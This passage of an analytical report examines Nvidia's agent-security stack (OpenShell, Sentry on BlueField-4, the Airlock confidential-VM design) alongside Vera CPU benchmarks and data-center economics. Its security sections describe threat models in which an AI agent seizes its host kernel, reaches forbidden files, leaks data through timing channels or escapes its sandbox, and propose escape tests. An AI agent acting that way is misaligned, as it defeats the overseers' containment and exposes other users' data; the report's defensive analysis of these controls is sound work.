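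The workspace design also relies on systems that the customer already has. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* divides the controls into six areas. For each, it lists what the design implements, what the customer's identity and platform systems must provide, and what still needs integration work. If employees share accounts, for example, OpenShell can't reliably show which of them started an agent.

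In a public cloud, the provider owns the physical machine and its network card. Gibson's report on the Berlin announcement doesn't list which layers each supported cloud offers. Nvidia lists cloud services as a use of BlueField-4, so some providers may offer Sentry. A customer who rents an ordinary virtual machine should assume it includes only OpenShell until the provider confirms otherwise.

Windows has the weakest support for now, since Nvidia's November documentation says the native version is not ready for production. On Linux, OpenShell uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce its kernel limits. Windows has neither, so Microsoft's containers must provide equivalent restrictions. Argus may not work on Windows either, even on a machine with a BlueField-4, because Nvidia describes its memory maps only for Linux kernels.

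The announcement ties Sentry to BlueField cards and doesn't say that the desk-side machines have one. Sentry's design also suits these machines poorly. A DGX Spark can run both the model and the agent, so there may be no network path between them for a card to block. Someone could also steal a machine kept in a shop or clinic, or plug something into it. OpenShell with a microVM is probably the best protection available for these machines, and owners should keep sensitive data off them where possible.

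### Airlock, a stronger wall around the supervisor

Most of these deployments rely on OpenShell's supervisor alone, so its separation from the agent is very important. Abdollahi and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Microsoft, argue that a supervisor's controls are only as strong as its isolation, and in November 2026 they published a design that strengthens that isolation.

The Airlock system uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor hides from the host's operating system. It puts the agent, its tools and OpenShell's broker in one machine and the supervisor and gateway in another. Airlock uses Arm's version of the technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture, and relies on a small piece of trusted firmware to isolate the two machines from each other.

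The agent's machine has two virtual devices, one for network connections and one for files, instead of its own network card and disk. The supervisor's machine operates both devices. Suppose the payroll agent takes over its machine's kernel and tries to open another department's payslips. The file rules in standard OpenShell would no longer work, but in Airlock the request still has to go to the supervisor's machine, which checks it against the file policy and refuses it.

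The two machines must alert each other whenever data is waiting. Normally the host passes these alerts on, which takes time and lets the host interfere. Airlock's firmware delivers them directly, which cut the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds across 50,000 exchanges.

For large data transfers, Airlock's socket throughput was 51–70% lower than between two programs in the same virtual machine. OpenShell's usual arrangement, with the agent and supervisor in separate containers, stayed within 13% of that baseline. Airlock's slowest result was still 4.1 Gb/s, more than most agents need to read web pages or call a model. File access slowed by at most 14% in most tests. The exception was a program that saved every small write to disk before continuing, where throughput fell by 35%.

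An agent called OpenClaw also ran 12 tasks, six times each with and without Airlock. The average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds with Airlock, or 7%. Work on the agent's own machine took 33% longer, but the total rose less because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. The 7% is approximate because the agent took a different number of steps each time. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% sooner with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps.

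Airlock can also send its log to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each new encrypted web connection waits until the service records it, so an intruder who later takes over the supervisor can't erase the record. The wait averaged 259 milliseconds per connection and added 3.8 seconds to a typical task.

### What the Airlock results leave open

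The researchers ran the speed tests on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board whose processor lacks Arm's confidential computing hardware, so software on the board imitated the missing features. According to the paper, no commercial processor with the hardware was available at the time, although its conclusion names Nvidia's Vera as a chip the design could run on. The researchers call their results a "best-effort approximation" and expect the design to run faster on real hardware.

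They also acknowledge several limits to the protection:

- Airlock trusts the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine. An attacker who takes over that machine defeats the controls, although the ledger keeps the earlier records.
- Physical attacks are out of scope, as are attempts to stop the system from working at all.
- The agent's machine still runs on the same hardware as the host, so the two could exchange information through timing or by competing for shared resources.
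- Confidential virtual machines protect memory but not stored files, which need separate encryption and protection against someone restoring an old copy.

Airlock also adds about 12,600 lines of code, any of which could contain a flaw. Only 629 of them are in the trusted firmware, where a flaw would matter most. The paper supports its security claims by reasoning about the design, while its experiments measure speed. Testing whether capable agents can break out would provide stronger evidence.

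### Airlock and Sentry compared

Both systems assume that an agent may take over its own kernel and that the host may be hostile, but they differ in what must remain trustworthy.

| | Airlock | Sentry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the controls run | A protected virtual machine on the agent's processor | A separate card |
| What must be sound | The Arm processor, its firmware and the supervisor's machine | The card, its firmware and software, and the network wiring |
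| Evidence about the agent | The file and network requests it makes | Network traffic and the host's memory |
| Control over files | Checks all file requests | Checks only storage that the host reaches through the card |

Sentry has its own processor and memory, so an agent has less opportunity to spy on it through shared hardware. Sentry can also stop a host's traffic without the host's cooperation. Airlock controls files better and protects the supervisor's keys from a hostile host. Sentry doesn't protect those keys, because standard OpenShell keeps them in the host's memory.

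A company that used both could not use Argus to monitor the agent's programs, as with other forms of confidential computing, but Tower could still check the traffic.

Abdollahi and colleagues suggest another combination, in which a DPU would do the work of Airlock's second virtual machine. They identify Nvidia's Sentry as an effort in that direction. This would work only if the DPU and the agent's machine verified each other and protected the data passing between them, and if the agent had no way to bypass the DPU. The DPU would then provide Airlock's control over files while keeping the supervisor off the agent's processor.

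### Nvidia watching Nvidia

A customer who buys the full architecture runs agents on Nvidia processors, inside Nvidia's runtime, with an Nvidia card supervising them. The title of Schilling's German news report, *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* (2026), means "Nvidia monitors Nvidia" and sums up the objection.

The worry is partly technical. A second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Reliability engineers often assume that a fraction *β* of failures have a common cause that disables both layers at once. If each layer fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is about

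*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

As an invented example, if each layer failed against 1% of attacks and the failures were independent, both would fail against one attack in 10,000. If a tenth of each layer's failures had a cause in common with the other's, both would fail against about 11 in 10,000. Even a modest overlap can therefore make joint failure much more likely. Two products from one company could fail together if they shared code, a stolen signing key or a mistaken assumption about how agents behave.

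Kerravala (2026) reports in *Nvidia built the AI factory* that in 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that let programs escape the containers meant to isolate them.

The other worry is that Nvidia has less reason than an outsider to look for embarrassing faults in its machines, because it sells both the machines and the product that would reveal those faults. It would also be the main source of information about a flaw in Sentry.

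Nvidia's design and partnerships offer three answers. One is to run Sentry on separate hardware, which deals well with an agent that takes over the host. But a flaw in Nvidia's own firmware or manufacturing could still affect both the host and Sentry's hardware.

OpenShell is also open source, so outsiders can inspect and change it. Abdollahi and colleagues did both, which is good evidence that the openness is useful. However, the openness covers only part of the system. The Berlin announcement calls OpenShell open source but describes Sentry only as a "unified security software framework". Tower builds on the open-source proxy Envoy, but that doesn't let a customer inspect what Nvidia added.

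The third answer is that other security companies take part. Kerravala, who is broadly favorable to the platform, notes that Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Fortinet already run products on Nvidia's security technology. TrendAI's detection software runs on BlueField and can block single files, quarantine a program's data or switch a suspicious program to read-only access while staff investigate. These companies have their own researchers and reputations, and may well detect attacks that Nvidia's software misses. But their products on BlueField depend on Nvidia's card and firmware, and the companies are Nvidia's business partners.

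A customer who wanted more independence could place another manufacturer's firewall between the BlueField-4 and the rest of the network. The firewall couldn't read encrypted requests without decrypting them again, but it could block unapproved destinations and record how much data left. If its records differed from Sentry's, the customer would have a reason to investigate. This costs more and adds another device to manage, so it makes most sense for agents with access to very sensitive data.

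### Independent testing

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of the whole architecture. The Airlock study comes closest, but it used OpenShell 0.1.2 without Sentry and measured how fast the modified system ran.

A test of the full design would need to start from a state in which OpenShell has already failed. Testers could give an agent control of the host's kernel and measure how much data it can send before Sentry cuts it off. They should also run hundreds of ordinary tasks to see how often Sentry quarantines an agent that has done nothing wrong. A third set of trials could use policies from real companies, since those would probably be looser than policies Nvidia's engineers wrote for a demonstration.

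Such a test would need many attempts. If 300 independent attempts to escape all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Attempts by the same model aren't fully independent, because they tend to be similar, so the testers would need several models. They would also have to repeat the work after major updates, and OpenShell went from version 0.1.6 to 0.1.7 in a week.

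## What Vera and Vera Rubin contribute

OpenShell and Sentry limit what an agent can do. Nvidia's case for the underlying hardware, the Vera CPU and the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, rests mostly on how quickly an agent finishes its work and how many agents a data center can run on a given supply of electricity.

### Where an agent's time goes

GPUs run an agent's model, and CPUs do nearly everything else. For the payroll agent, CPUs start the sandbox, compile the code, run the tests, search files, query databases and run the harness. GPU and CPU work alternate because, as Nvidia notes, a tool call must finish before the next model call can use its result.

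Faster tools therefore shorten only part of the task. Let *f* be the share of the task's time that tools take, and suppose a new CPU runs them *s* times faster. If the whole task used to take one unit of time, the model still needs 1 − *f*, and the tools now need *f*/*s*. The task as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law. If tools ran twice as fast, a ten-minute task would take eight minutes if tools had accounted for 40% of the time, and six minutes if they had accounted for 80%, which are speedups of 1.25 and 1.67 times. In the 40% case, even infinitely fast tools couldn't bring the task below six minutes, because the model's work takes that long.

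The benefit of a faster CPU depends heavily on *f*. In the Airlock tests, the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model, so *f* was below 0.3, and doubling the speed of its tools would have made the tasks at most 1.18 times faster. A server would have finished the tool work sooner than the development board used in those tests, so *f* would have been even smaller. An agent that compiles a large program or runs a long test suite could have a much higher *f*, so buyers should measure it on their own tasks.

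Nvidia supports its case for fast cores with records of 163,594 agent sessions, over 97% of which had a unique pattern of steps. The sessions were mostly long chains in which each step depended on the last, with occasional bursts of parallel work. In one 33-minute Claude Code session, the main agent spent most of the time on such a chain. Extra cores help only with the parallel work, so faster cores are needed to get through the chain sooner. However, the chain includes the model's reasoning, so its length doesn't show that the CPU was the slow part.

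Slow tools can also waste GPU capacity. A GPU can serve other agents while one agent's tests run. But the server usually keeps intermediate results from each agent's record, called the KV cache, so that the model needn't process the whole record again at the next step. While the payroll agent waits for its tests, its cache either takes up scarce GPU memory or has to move to slower storage.

The waste is more direct in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. GPUs generate thousands of attempts at a programming task, and CPUs run and test the resulting code. Nvidia writes that some tests finish too late to influence the next training step. The GPUs' work on those attempts is lost, and the model takes longer to learn.

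### Inside a Vera CPU

Vera has 88 cores, each of which can run programs independently. Nvidia designed these cores, called Olympus, whereas its previous CPU, Grace, mostly used ready-made Arm cores. An Olympus core can take in ten instructions per clock cycle. It also predicts which way a program will branch, so it can start on the next instructions before the branch is decided. This should help compilers, Python programs and harnesses, which branch constantly. Nvidia says an Olympus core completes 50% more instructions per cycle than a Grace core.

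Each core can run two threads (separate streams of instructions) at once, for a total of 176. Nvidia calls this design Spatial Multithreading and says it gives each thread steadier performance than designs in which threads take turns using parts of the core.

The Scalable Coherency Fabric connects Vera's cores to one another, a shared cache and memory. Nvidia gives its bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the chip can exchange data with the other, as 3.4 terabytes per second. All of Vera's cores are on one chip, so a sandbox should run about equally fast on any of them. Many other server CPUs spread their cores over several small chips, and a program can slow down when its data is on a different chip.

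Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory common in phones and laptops. Each CPU supports up to 1.5 TB of it, with up to 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth, or about 17 GB and 14 GB/s per core. Nvidia says the memory uses less than 30 watts, compared with more than 100 for conventional DDR5.

For many small sandboxes, the speed of each core probably matters most, followed by memory capacity, since every sandbox needs its own share. Memory bandwidth matters less for ordinary harness work. DeepInfra, a cloud company that runs agents for customers, reports in *We Benchmarked NVIDIA Vera, the CPU for Agents. Here's What We Measured* (2026) that cache misses were below 1% on such work, so the cores rarely had to wait for main memory. An agent that searches a large database would use more of the bandwidth.

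### Vera against x86 CPUs

In its Berlin announcement, as Gibson reprints it, Nvidia says Vera has twice the performance of x86 processors, without naming a specific processor or workload. On its product page, Nvidia more carefully claims "up to 2x faster performance on critical agentic workloads".

*Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026), a November post, describes Nvidia's analysis of a 100-megawatt data center, which compared Vera with two unnamed x86 CPUs. Vera ran agents twice as fast as the more energy-efficient CPU and supported 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the faster one. The twofold speed advantage is over a chip that gives up some speed to save power, so Vera's lead over the fastest x86 CPU is presumably smaller.

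DeepInfra's test supports that reading. The company recorded traffic from one of its agents and replayed it on four CPUs, using 20 cores of each. It measured how long each CPU took to complete a step of the agent's orchestration work, first in an ordinary container and then in a microVM. No model ran during the test, so differences in the model's answers couldn't affect the result.

| CPU | In a container | In a microVM | Vera's lead in a container | Vera's lead in a microVM |
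| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Vera | 29 ms | 58 ms | – | – |
| AMD Turin | 35 ms | 87 ms | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| Intel Granite Rapids | 51 ms | 103 ms | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 64 ms | 122 ms | 2.2× | 2.1× |

DeepInfra's headline figure of 2.2 times as fast comes from comparing Vera with Sapphire Rapids, the oldest chip in the group. Coutand's post misreports it as a lead over "the best x86 processor", which was AMD's Turin. Vera was only 1.2 times as fast as Turin in a container. If tools take 40% of a task's time, that difference speeds up the whole task by about 7%.

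The test is useful because DeepInfra chose the workload and the basis of comparison before the hardware arrived, but DeepInfra had early access to Vera and plans to use it. It also found that a machine's settings affect its speed. One of its own Granite Rapids machines, which it had tuned to feed GPUs, ran agent work more slowly than a cloud provider's standard version of the same chip.

Nvidia has published or promoted many other results, mostly from its customers. The best-known ones come from CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computers. They appear in an AI-generated summary above Nvidia's technical post on the architecture. Most of the other results in the table below come from Coutand and Burke (2026), *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results*. The description of Modal's comparison machine comes from EconoTimes' *Modal Plans Nvidia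 Vera CPUs for AI Sandboxes After Throughput Tests* (2026).

| Tester | Workload | Comparison machine | Vera's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | Starting sandboxes | "A leading x86 CPU" | More than 3× |
| CoreWeave | Completing an agent loop | "A leading x86 CPU" | 1.8× |
| Perplexity | Agents' coding tasks | Its x86 production machines | 1.5× |
| Perplexity | Starting many sandboxes at once | Its x86 production machines | 1.9× |
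| Daytona | Bringing 1,000 sandboxes online | Unnamed x86 | 8.2× (10.8 against 88.4 seconds) |
| Modal | Sandbox tasks under heavy load | Intel Granite Rapids | Up to 2× |
| Prime Intellect | Sandboxes for reinforcement learning | Unnamed x86 | 1.3× per CPU |
| DuckLabs | Database queries | Intel Xeon 6 | About 1.5× |
| Nvidia | Agentic tests in SPEC CPU 2026, an industry benchmark | 128-core AMD Turin | 1.8× |

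CoreWeave probably timed mainly the CPU's share of the work when it measured a 1.8-times speedup. If so, complete tasks would speed up by less. If its loop had included the model's inference time, tools would have had to take up 89% of the loop, assuming Vera ran them twice as fast. Daytona's result is so far above the others that something besides core speed, such as storage or the sandbox software, probably contributed.

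Burke warns that nearly all of these numbers come from Nvidia or its partners. CoreWeave is an especially close partner. Wccftech reported that Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave shares at $87.20 each in a deal that also gave CoreWeave early access to Vera. The testers had reason to want accurate results because they were deciding what to buy, but Nvidia had less reason to promote disappointing ones.

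Phoronix, a website that tests Linux hardware, ran a broader set of benchmarks in May. On average, Vera was about 10% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*. Vera has 88 cores and the AMD chip has 64, so the 10% lead doesn't necessarily mean that each Vera core is faster. The benchmarks were only partly independent, although HotHardware called them the first independent benchmarks of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* reports that Nvidia curated the tests and hosted them at its headquarters.

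AMD reached the opposite conclusion about whole racks. AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) estimates that, with 100 kilowatts of power, a rack of 192-core Turin chips would do 2.37 times as much work as a rack of Veras, and a rack of AMD's newer 256-core Venice chips would do 3.30 times as much. AMD didn't measure Vera but multiplied earlier results for Grace by 1.63, Vera's average improvement over Grace in the Phoronix tests. The six workloads were ordinary server jobs, such as web serving and databases. The method measures the total work a rack can do, which favors chips with many cores, rather than how soon a single tool call finishes.

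The companies also disagree about individual cores. AMD estimates that a core in the 64-core Venice is 27% faster than one in Vera, while Nvidia says a Vera core is up to 50% faster than a Venice core on compilers, Python and similar work. Nvidia's figure is also an estimate, since Nvidia took an overall score for Venice and used its own measurements of Turin to work out the likely score on each workload. The two companies may also have used different versions of Venice in their comparisons.

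The evidence that Vera has a large lead over Intel is fairly good, since several companies found a lead of 1.5 to 2 times on their own work. Against AMD's fast chips, the best-documented lead is 10–20%, or about 50% inside microVMs. Only a side-by-side test with AMD's Venice, on agent tasks that outsiders choose, could settle the rest of the dispute.

### How many agents fit in a rack

Nvidia sells Vera in a dedicated CPU rack, separate from the NVL72. Nvidia says the rack holds up to 256 CPUs and supports more than 22,500 environments at once. At 88 cores per CPU, a full rack has 22,528 cores, or about one per environment. With maximum memory, each environment would also have about 17 GB.

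CoreWeave's figure is over 11,000 environments per rack. If its rack also had 256 CPUs, each environment had about two cores. But a rack with 128 CPUs would have 11,264 cores, which is close to CoreWeave's figure and again gives one core per environment. We would need to know how many CPUs CoreWeave's rack had to tell which is right.

Either way, the figure seems to be based on the core count rather than the point at which agents become too slow. One core per environment suits reinforcement learning, where tests can keep a core continuously busy. An ordinary agent leaves its core idle while it waits for the model, so several agents can share one. DeepInfra ran 256 agents in microVMs on 20 Vera cores, or about 13 per core, while keeping 99% of responses under six seconds. The x86 chips usually supported 160 agents, though Granite Rapids supported as many as 192.

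A full Vera CPU handled at least 574 of DeepInfra's agents within the same limit. If every CPU in the rack did as well, the rack could hold about 147,000 agents, each with roughly 2.6 GB of memory. That is a rough upper guess, because the agents would also compete for the rack's network and storage. DeepInfra used its own harness, and OpenShell's supervisors would take up some of the capacity. Sentry should free some capacity by moving infrastructure work to the BlueField-4 card.

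Starting sandboxes may be a tighter limit than running them. In DeepInfra's test on the full CPU, its software could not start microVMs fast enough to use all of Vera's processing power. DeepInfra also found that microVMs made typical work 1.5 to 2 times slower and made starting a new process 5 to 13.5 times slower, depending on the chip. A coding agent constantly runs commands, each of which starts a new process. DeepInfra concludes that isolation slows agent hosts more than any difference between CPUs does, so improving the sandbox software might help as much as a new chip.

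### What the NVL72 does for the models

CoreWeave describes an NVL72 rack as having 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, which NVLink connects at a total of 260 TB/s. The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so they are split across many. Those GPUs must exchange intermediate results for every piece of text they generate, so they need a fast connection. The Vera CPUs in this rack mainly prepare data for the GPUs.

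According to the Berlin announcement, the NVL72 delivers "30x higher throughput per megawatt" for agentic workloads. Throughput here means the amount of text the system processes per second, usually counted in tokens (words or parts of words). Many data centers can't get more electricity, so their output depends on how much text they process per megawatt. The sentence containing the 30x figure doesn't identify the older system used for comparison or the model that was run.

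The closest measured result is a third of Nvidia's figure of 30. CoreWeave reported ten times as many tokens per megawatt as on Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation. Burke adds that the model was DeepSeek-R1, and that CoreWeave compared the systems at many response speeds. Response speed affects the comparison because a GPU can produce more text in total by handling many requests together, but each user then waits longer. A company that picked only the most favorable speed could report a much larger gain. Nvidia's figure could come from such a choice, an older comparison machine or a different model.

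Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used its SWE-2 model to compare a Vera Rubin NVL72 at CoreWeave with a GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell rack. Patrizio (2026) reports in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that total token throughput rose by up to 4.8 times, and output throughput for reinforcement learning by 3.8 times. These results don't contradict CoreWeave's tenfold gain, which is per megawatt. For a company that runs coding agents, Cognition's figures are probably the better guide to how much more work a rack can do.

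CoreWeave expects its numbers to improve as engineers tune the software, as happened with the previous generation. That seems likely, although Blackwell systems may keep improving too.

Faster models also make the CPU matter more. Suppose an agent spends 70% of its time on the model and 30% on tools, and a new GPU system halves the model's time. Tools then take 46% of the shorter task, and doubling their speed makes the task 1.3 times faster, compared with 1.18 times without the new GPUs. This is a good argument for upgrading GPUs and CPUs together. Coutand, who markets Vera at Nvidia, gives a similar account of the chip's origin in *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure* (Gayton, 2026), saying the company built it because CPUs were becoming a bottleneck in its AI systems. The example works only if the operator uses the new GPUs to answer each agent sooner. Using them to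 serve more agents at the old speed leaves *f* unchanged.

### The Vera RTX PRO Server and agent skills

The Vera RTX PRO Server puts GPUs next to the CPUs that run the tools. *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026) lists the server's main parts as Vera CPUs, RTX PRO Blackwell GPUs, ConnectX-9 network adapters and BlueField-4 cards. Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and other manufacturers expect to sell it in the first half of 2027.

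Nvidia claims up to 200 times the speed of x86-only servers for tools that use its CUDA-X libraries, which do their heavy computation on GPUs. Because this compares a server with GPUs to one without, it is little evidence of what Vera contributes. Comparing the new server with one of Nvidia's existing x86 RTX PRO servers, using the same GPUs, would show what Vera adds.

A 200-fold speedup in tool work also speeds up the whole task by much less. If tool work originally took 40% of a task's time and all of it used CUDA-X, the task would run 1.66 times as fast, compared with 1.25 times if the tools only doubled in speed. The payroll agent would gain less, because compiling code and running `gh` don't use these libraries. An agent that analyzes millions of payroll records might gain a lot.

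Some companies may also hesitate to move from x86 to Arm. C.R. Howdyshell, who runs Advizex, a company that installs Nvidia systems, told Martin that many businesses are used to x86 and new to Arm. Most common Linux tools have Arm versions, but a business that depends on an old program without one would have to replace it or keep an x86 server to run it.

An agent skill is usually a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the harness gives the model when a task calls for a specialized tool. The 60% gain in accuracy that Nvidia reports for its verified skills means little without the starting score and the list of tasks. A 60% increase would take an agent from 50 completed tasks out of 100 to 80, or from 10 to 16. A skill that prevents failed attempts would save both GPU and CPU time, and could easily matter more than a faster processor.

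### Security properties of Vera itself

OpenShell's controls also work on x86 Linux servers, so they don't require Vera. A company can keep the record of a task in-house by running the model on an NVL72 or any other machine that can run it.

Nvidia claims that Spatial Multithreading gives threads "stronger isolation", although the claim appears in a passage about steady performance. If the design also made it harder for one thread to learn about another from its timing, it would help limit the hidden channels through which agents leak information. Nvidia's post doesn't describe a security test, and threads on different cores still share a cache and memory. Giving each sensitive sandbox its own core is a simpler precaution and removes the most direct kind of sharing.

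Confidential computing could be Vera's more important contribution. Wccftech lists it among the chip's features, and a design like Airlock needs it. The standard architecture doesn't use it to protect the supervisor, so buying the chip doesn't yet give customers that protection.

Nvidia says each CPU in a Vera rack connects to a BlueField-4 card, which for now provides the rack's main security benefit. Model traffic could easily bypass that card. For example, DeepInfra ran a small language model on Vera's spare cores alongside 256 agents. If those agents had used that model, their requests could have stayed inside the machine.

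Vera's speed may also make companies more willing to use stronger isolation. In DeepInfra's test, Vera finished a step in 58 milliseconds inside a microVM, while Sapphire Rapids took 64 milliseconds without one. A company replacing servers of that generation could give every agent its own kernel and still run this kind of work slightly faster than before.

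## Nvidia's case that agents are the main data-center workload

Buying Vera, OpenShell and Sentry together makes sense only for a customer that runs a lot of agents. Nvidia argues that most large companies will run a lot of them and should design their data centers accordingly.

### The argument in Berlin

*Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spent surprisingly little of his Berlin keynote on chips. Huang argued that AI is now held back by how fast companies can build data centers, how much power they can get, and whether they can run AI securely and use their own data. He told the audience that "AI is a manufacturing industry" and that data centers are its factories.

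Nvidia describes an agent as a combination of a model, a harness, a sandbox, knowledge and tools. Its Rubin GPUs, Vera CPUs and OpenShell cover most of these components. For knowledge, Nvidia introduced two products at the Berlin conference: the Agent Knowledge Foundation, an addition to its Agent Toolkit, and Kumo, a family of models for structured data.

In the launch statement that Gibson reprints, Huang says he expects enterprises to deploy "billions of AI agents" and concludes that "safety and control must be built into the computing architecture." If enterprises deploy that many agents and each needs all five parts, a data center designed mainly around GPUs will run short of the other parts.

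However, the number of agents alone is a poor guide to how much hardware they need. At one core per agent, a billion agents working at the same time would fill about 44,000 of Nvidia's 256-CPU Vera racks. At the density DeepInfra measured on a full Vera CPU, they would fill about 6,800. If each agent worked for only an hour a day, and the hours were spread evenly, fewer than 300 racks would be enough at that density.

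Huang, the argument's best-known advocate, resigned in November, but Nvidia's plans don't appear to have changed. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, the finance chief and now interim chief executive, as saying that "our roadmap is on track".

### Do agents already use most of the computing?

"Agents are the main workload" can mean that agents already use most data-center computing, that they account for most of its growth, or that they will use most of it in the future. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Huang's launch statement describes companies that "prepare to deploy" agents, so it supports only the claim about the future.

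Agents could plausibly use a large share already, because each task involves so much text. Suppose an agent's record starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with every step. Over *n* steps, the harness sends the model a total of

1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens. For 50 steps, that is about 1.3 million tokens, compared with 1,000 for a single chat question of the same starting length. A server that keeps the intermediate results from earlier steps has to process only the new text, which is 50,000 tokens. The agent's task therefore takes at least 50 times as much reading as the chat question. At that ratio, agents would do more than half of the reading if they made up just over 2% of all tasks and questions.

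This example leaves out training, which also uses a great deal of computing. An analyst could count reinforcement learning on programming tasks as training or as agent use, and the choice might decide which category is larger. Agents' share also depends on the unit of measurement. Chatbots need few tools, so agents would have a larger share of CPU time than of GPU time.

In its latest results, published on 17 November, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that. These figures measure hardware sales, and customers can use the same hardware for different jobs. In the Berlin announcement, Nvidia itself calls Vera Rubin "fungible" across the main stages of training and inference (running a trained model), so the sale of a Vera Rubin rack is not evidence that its owner runs agents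 on it.

Nvidia's headline results thus don't establish agents' current share of data-center workload. Model providers are better placed than Nvidia to measure it, because they can see which responses contain tool calls. A cloud company that rents out whole machines may not know what its customers run on them. A good estimate would need GPU hours, CPU hours and electricity use from several large providers, with reinforcement learning counted separately.

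### Are they driving the growth?

Agents could account for most of the growth in computing while still using less than half of the total. If total computing grows by a factor of *g* and agents' share rises from *a*₁ to *a*₂, the fraction of the growth that comes from agents is

(*g* × *a*₂ − *a*₁) / (*g* − 1).

Suppose total computing doubles in a year while agents' share of it rises from 10% to 40%. Agents would then account for 70% of the growth but still use less computing than all other workloads combined.

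The best clue in Nvidia's results is the breakdown by customer. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's regulatory filing, hyperscale customers (the largest cloud and internet companies) bought $60.1 billion of data-center products. A second group, "AI Clouds/Industrial/Enterprise", bought $47.5 billion, up 195% from a year earlier. The growth rates imply that sales to hyperscale customers rose by about 71% and that the second group accounted for about 56% of the total increase.

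That would be consistent with ordinary businesses rushing to run agents, but the second group also includes specialized AI clouds such as CoreWeave. These clouds rent machines to AI labs, so some of the increase must come from labs training models or serving chatbots. A separate figure for industrial and enterprise customers would be more useful, although even they use GPUs for things other than agents.

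The results also cannot show whether the OpenShell Reference Architecture helps sales, because the quarter ended four days after the Berlin announcement.

Nvidia's descriptions of demand usually mention agents alongside other workloads. The summary in Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of Huang's March keynote lists inference, reasoning, agents and physical AI (robots and other machines that act in the real world) as the workloads behind the company's development. These overlap, since agents also use inference and reasoning. An undated item on Nvidia's homepage describes a deal with Amazon's cloud division for two million additional GPUs, with infrastructure for "agentic and physical AI", but doesn't give the number of GPUs for each.

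### Will they dominate later?

In the invented example, agents would reach half of all computing the next year if their own computing doubled while other computing grew by a third again. Their computing had just grown eightfold, but rapid growth from a small base often slows, and the forecast depends on when it does.

Nvidia's customers and executives expect agents to be widely used. StorageReview quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company will use Vera Rubin to run "more powerful models and agents at massive scale". Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said in a Red Hat announcement in May that "every company will need an AI factory" to build and govern its "digital workers". OpenAI and Nvidia both have an interest in that future, and neither statement includes a date or an estimate of agents' share of data-center workloads.

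Nvidia's supplier commitments and growth forecast show that it expects demand for computing to keep rising. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, secwatch.observer reports. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Kress also raised the growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. But Nvidia's main systems can do many jobs, so demand could rise as it expects even if agents don't become the main workload.

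A company can choose hardware based on its own workloads without knowing whether agents are the main data-center workload worldwide. If its agents spend most of their time compiling code and running tests, it may need more CPUs even if agents use only a tenth of the world's computing. A company that mostly trains models may need few Vera racks, however popular agents become elsewhere.

### How security helps Nvidia sell more than GPUs

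Data centers bring in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and its gross margin is about 75%. A company that rents its models from OpenAI or Anthropic needs no GPUs of its own and can run the harnesses on x86 servers it already has, in which case Nvidia would earn nothing directly from that company's agents.

The reference architecture gives a company that buys no GPUs two reasons to buy other hardware from Nvidia. A security team that wants Sentry's out-of-band monitoring needs BlueField-4 DPUs. The main reason to buy Vera CPUs is speed. Nvidia can sell such a customer a whole rack of Vera CPUs and BlueField-4 cards.

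The breakdown by customer doesn't show how much Nvidia earns from CPUs and networking. Even if it did, a rise in CPU sales could just mean that Nvidia had sold more GPU racks, because every NVL72 also contains Vera CPUs. Networking sales would also include the links and switches that connect GPUs to each other. The most useful figures would be sales of dedicated Vera racks and of BlueField-4 cards for machines that run agents.

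Security can also help sell GPUs. On stage in Berlin, Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt AI factory costs about $50 billion and should earn about $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay costs about $10 billion in revenue. He was talking about construction, but the same arithmetic applies to a company that has the machines and won't let agents use them. If security concerns left a tenth of the factory idle for a year, its owner would lose about $4 billion in revenue, which could make a few thousand network cards look inexpensive.

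The estimate probably overstates the loss. An owner who can't yet run agents could rent the machines to someone who wants to train a model. A delay also postpones some revenue rather than eliminating it, although chips lose value as newer ones arrive. The $40 billion figure also depends on the owner selling nearly everything the factory produces.

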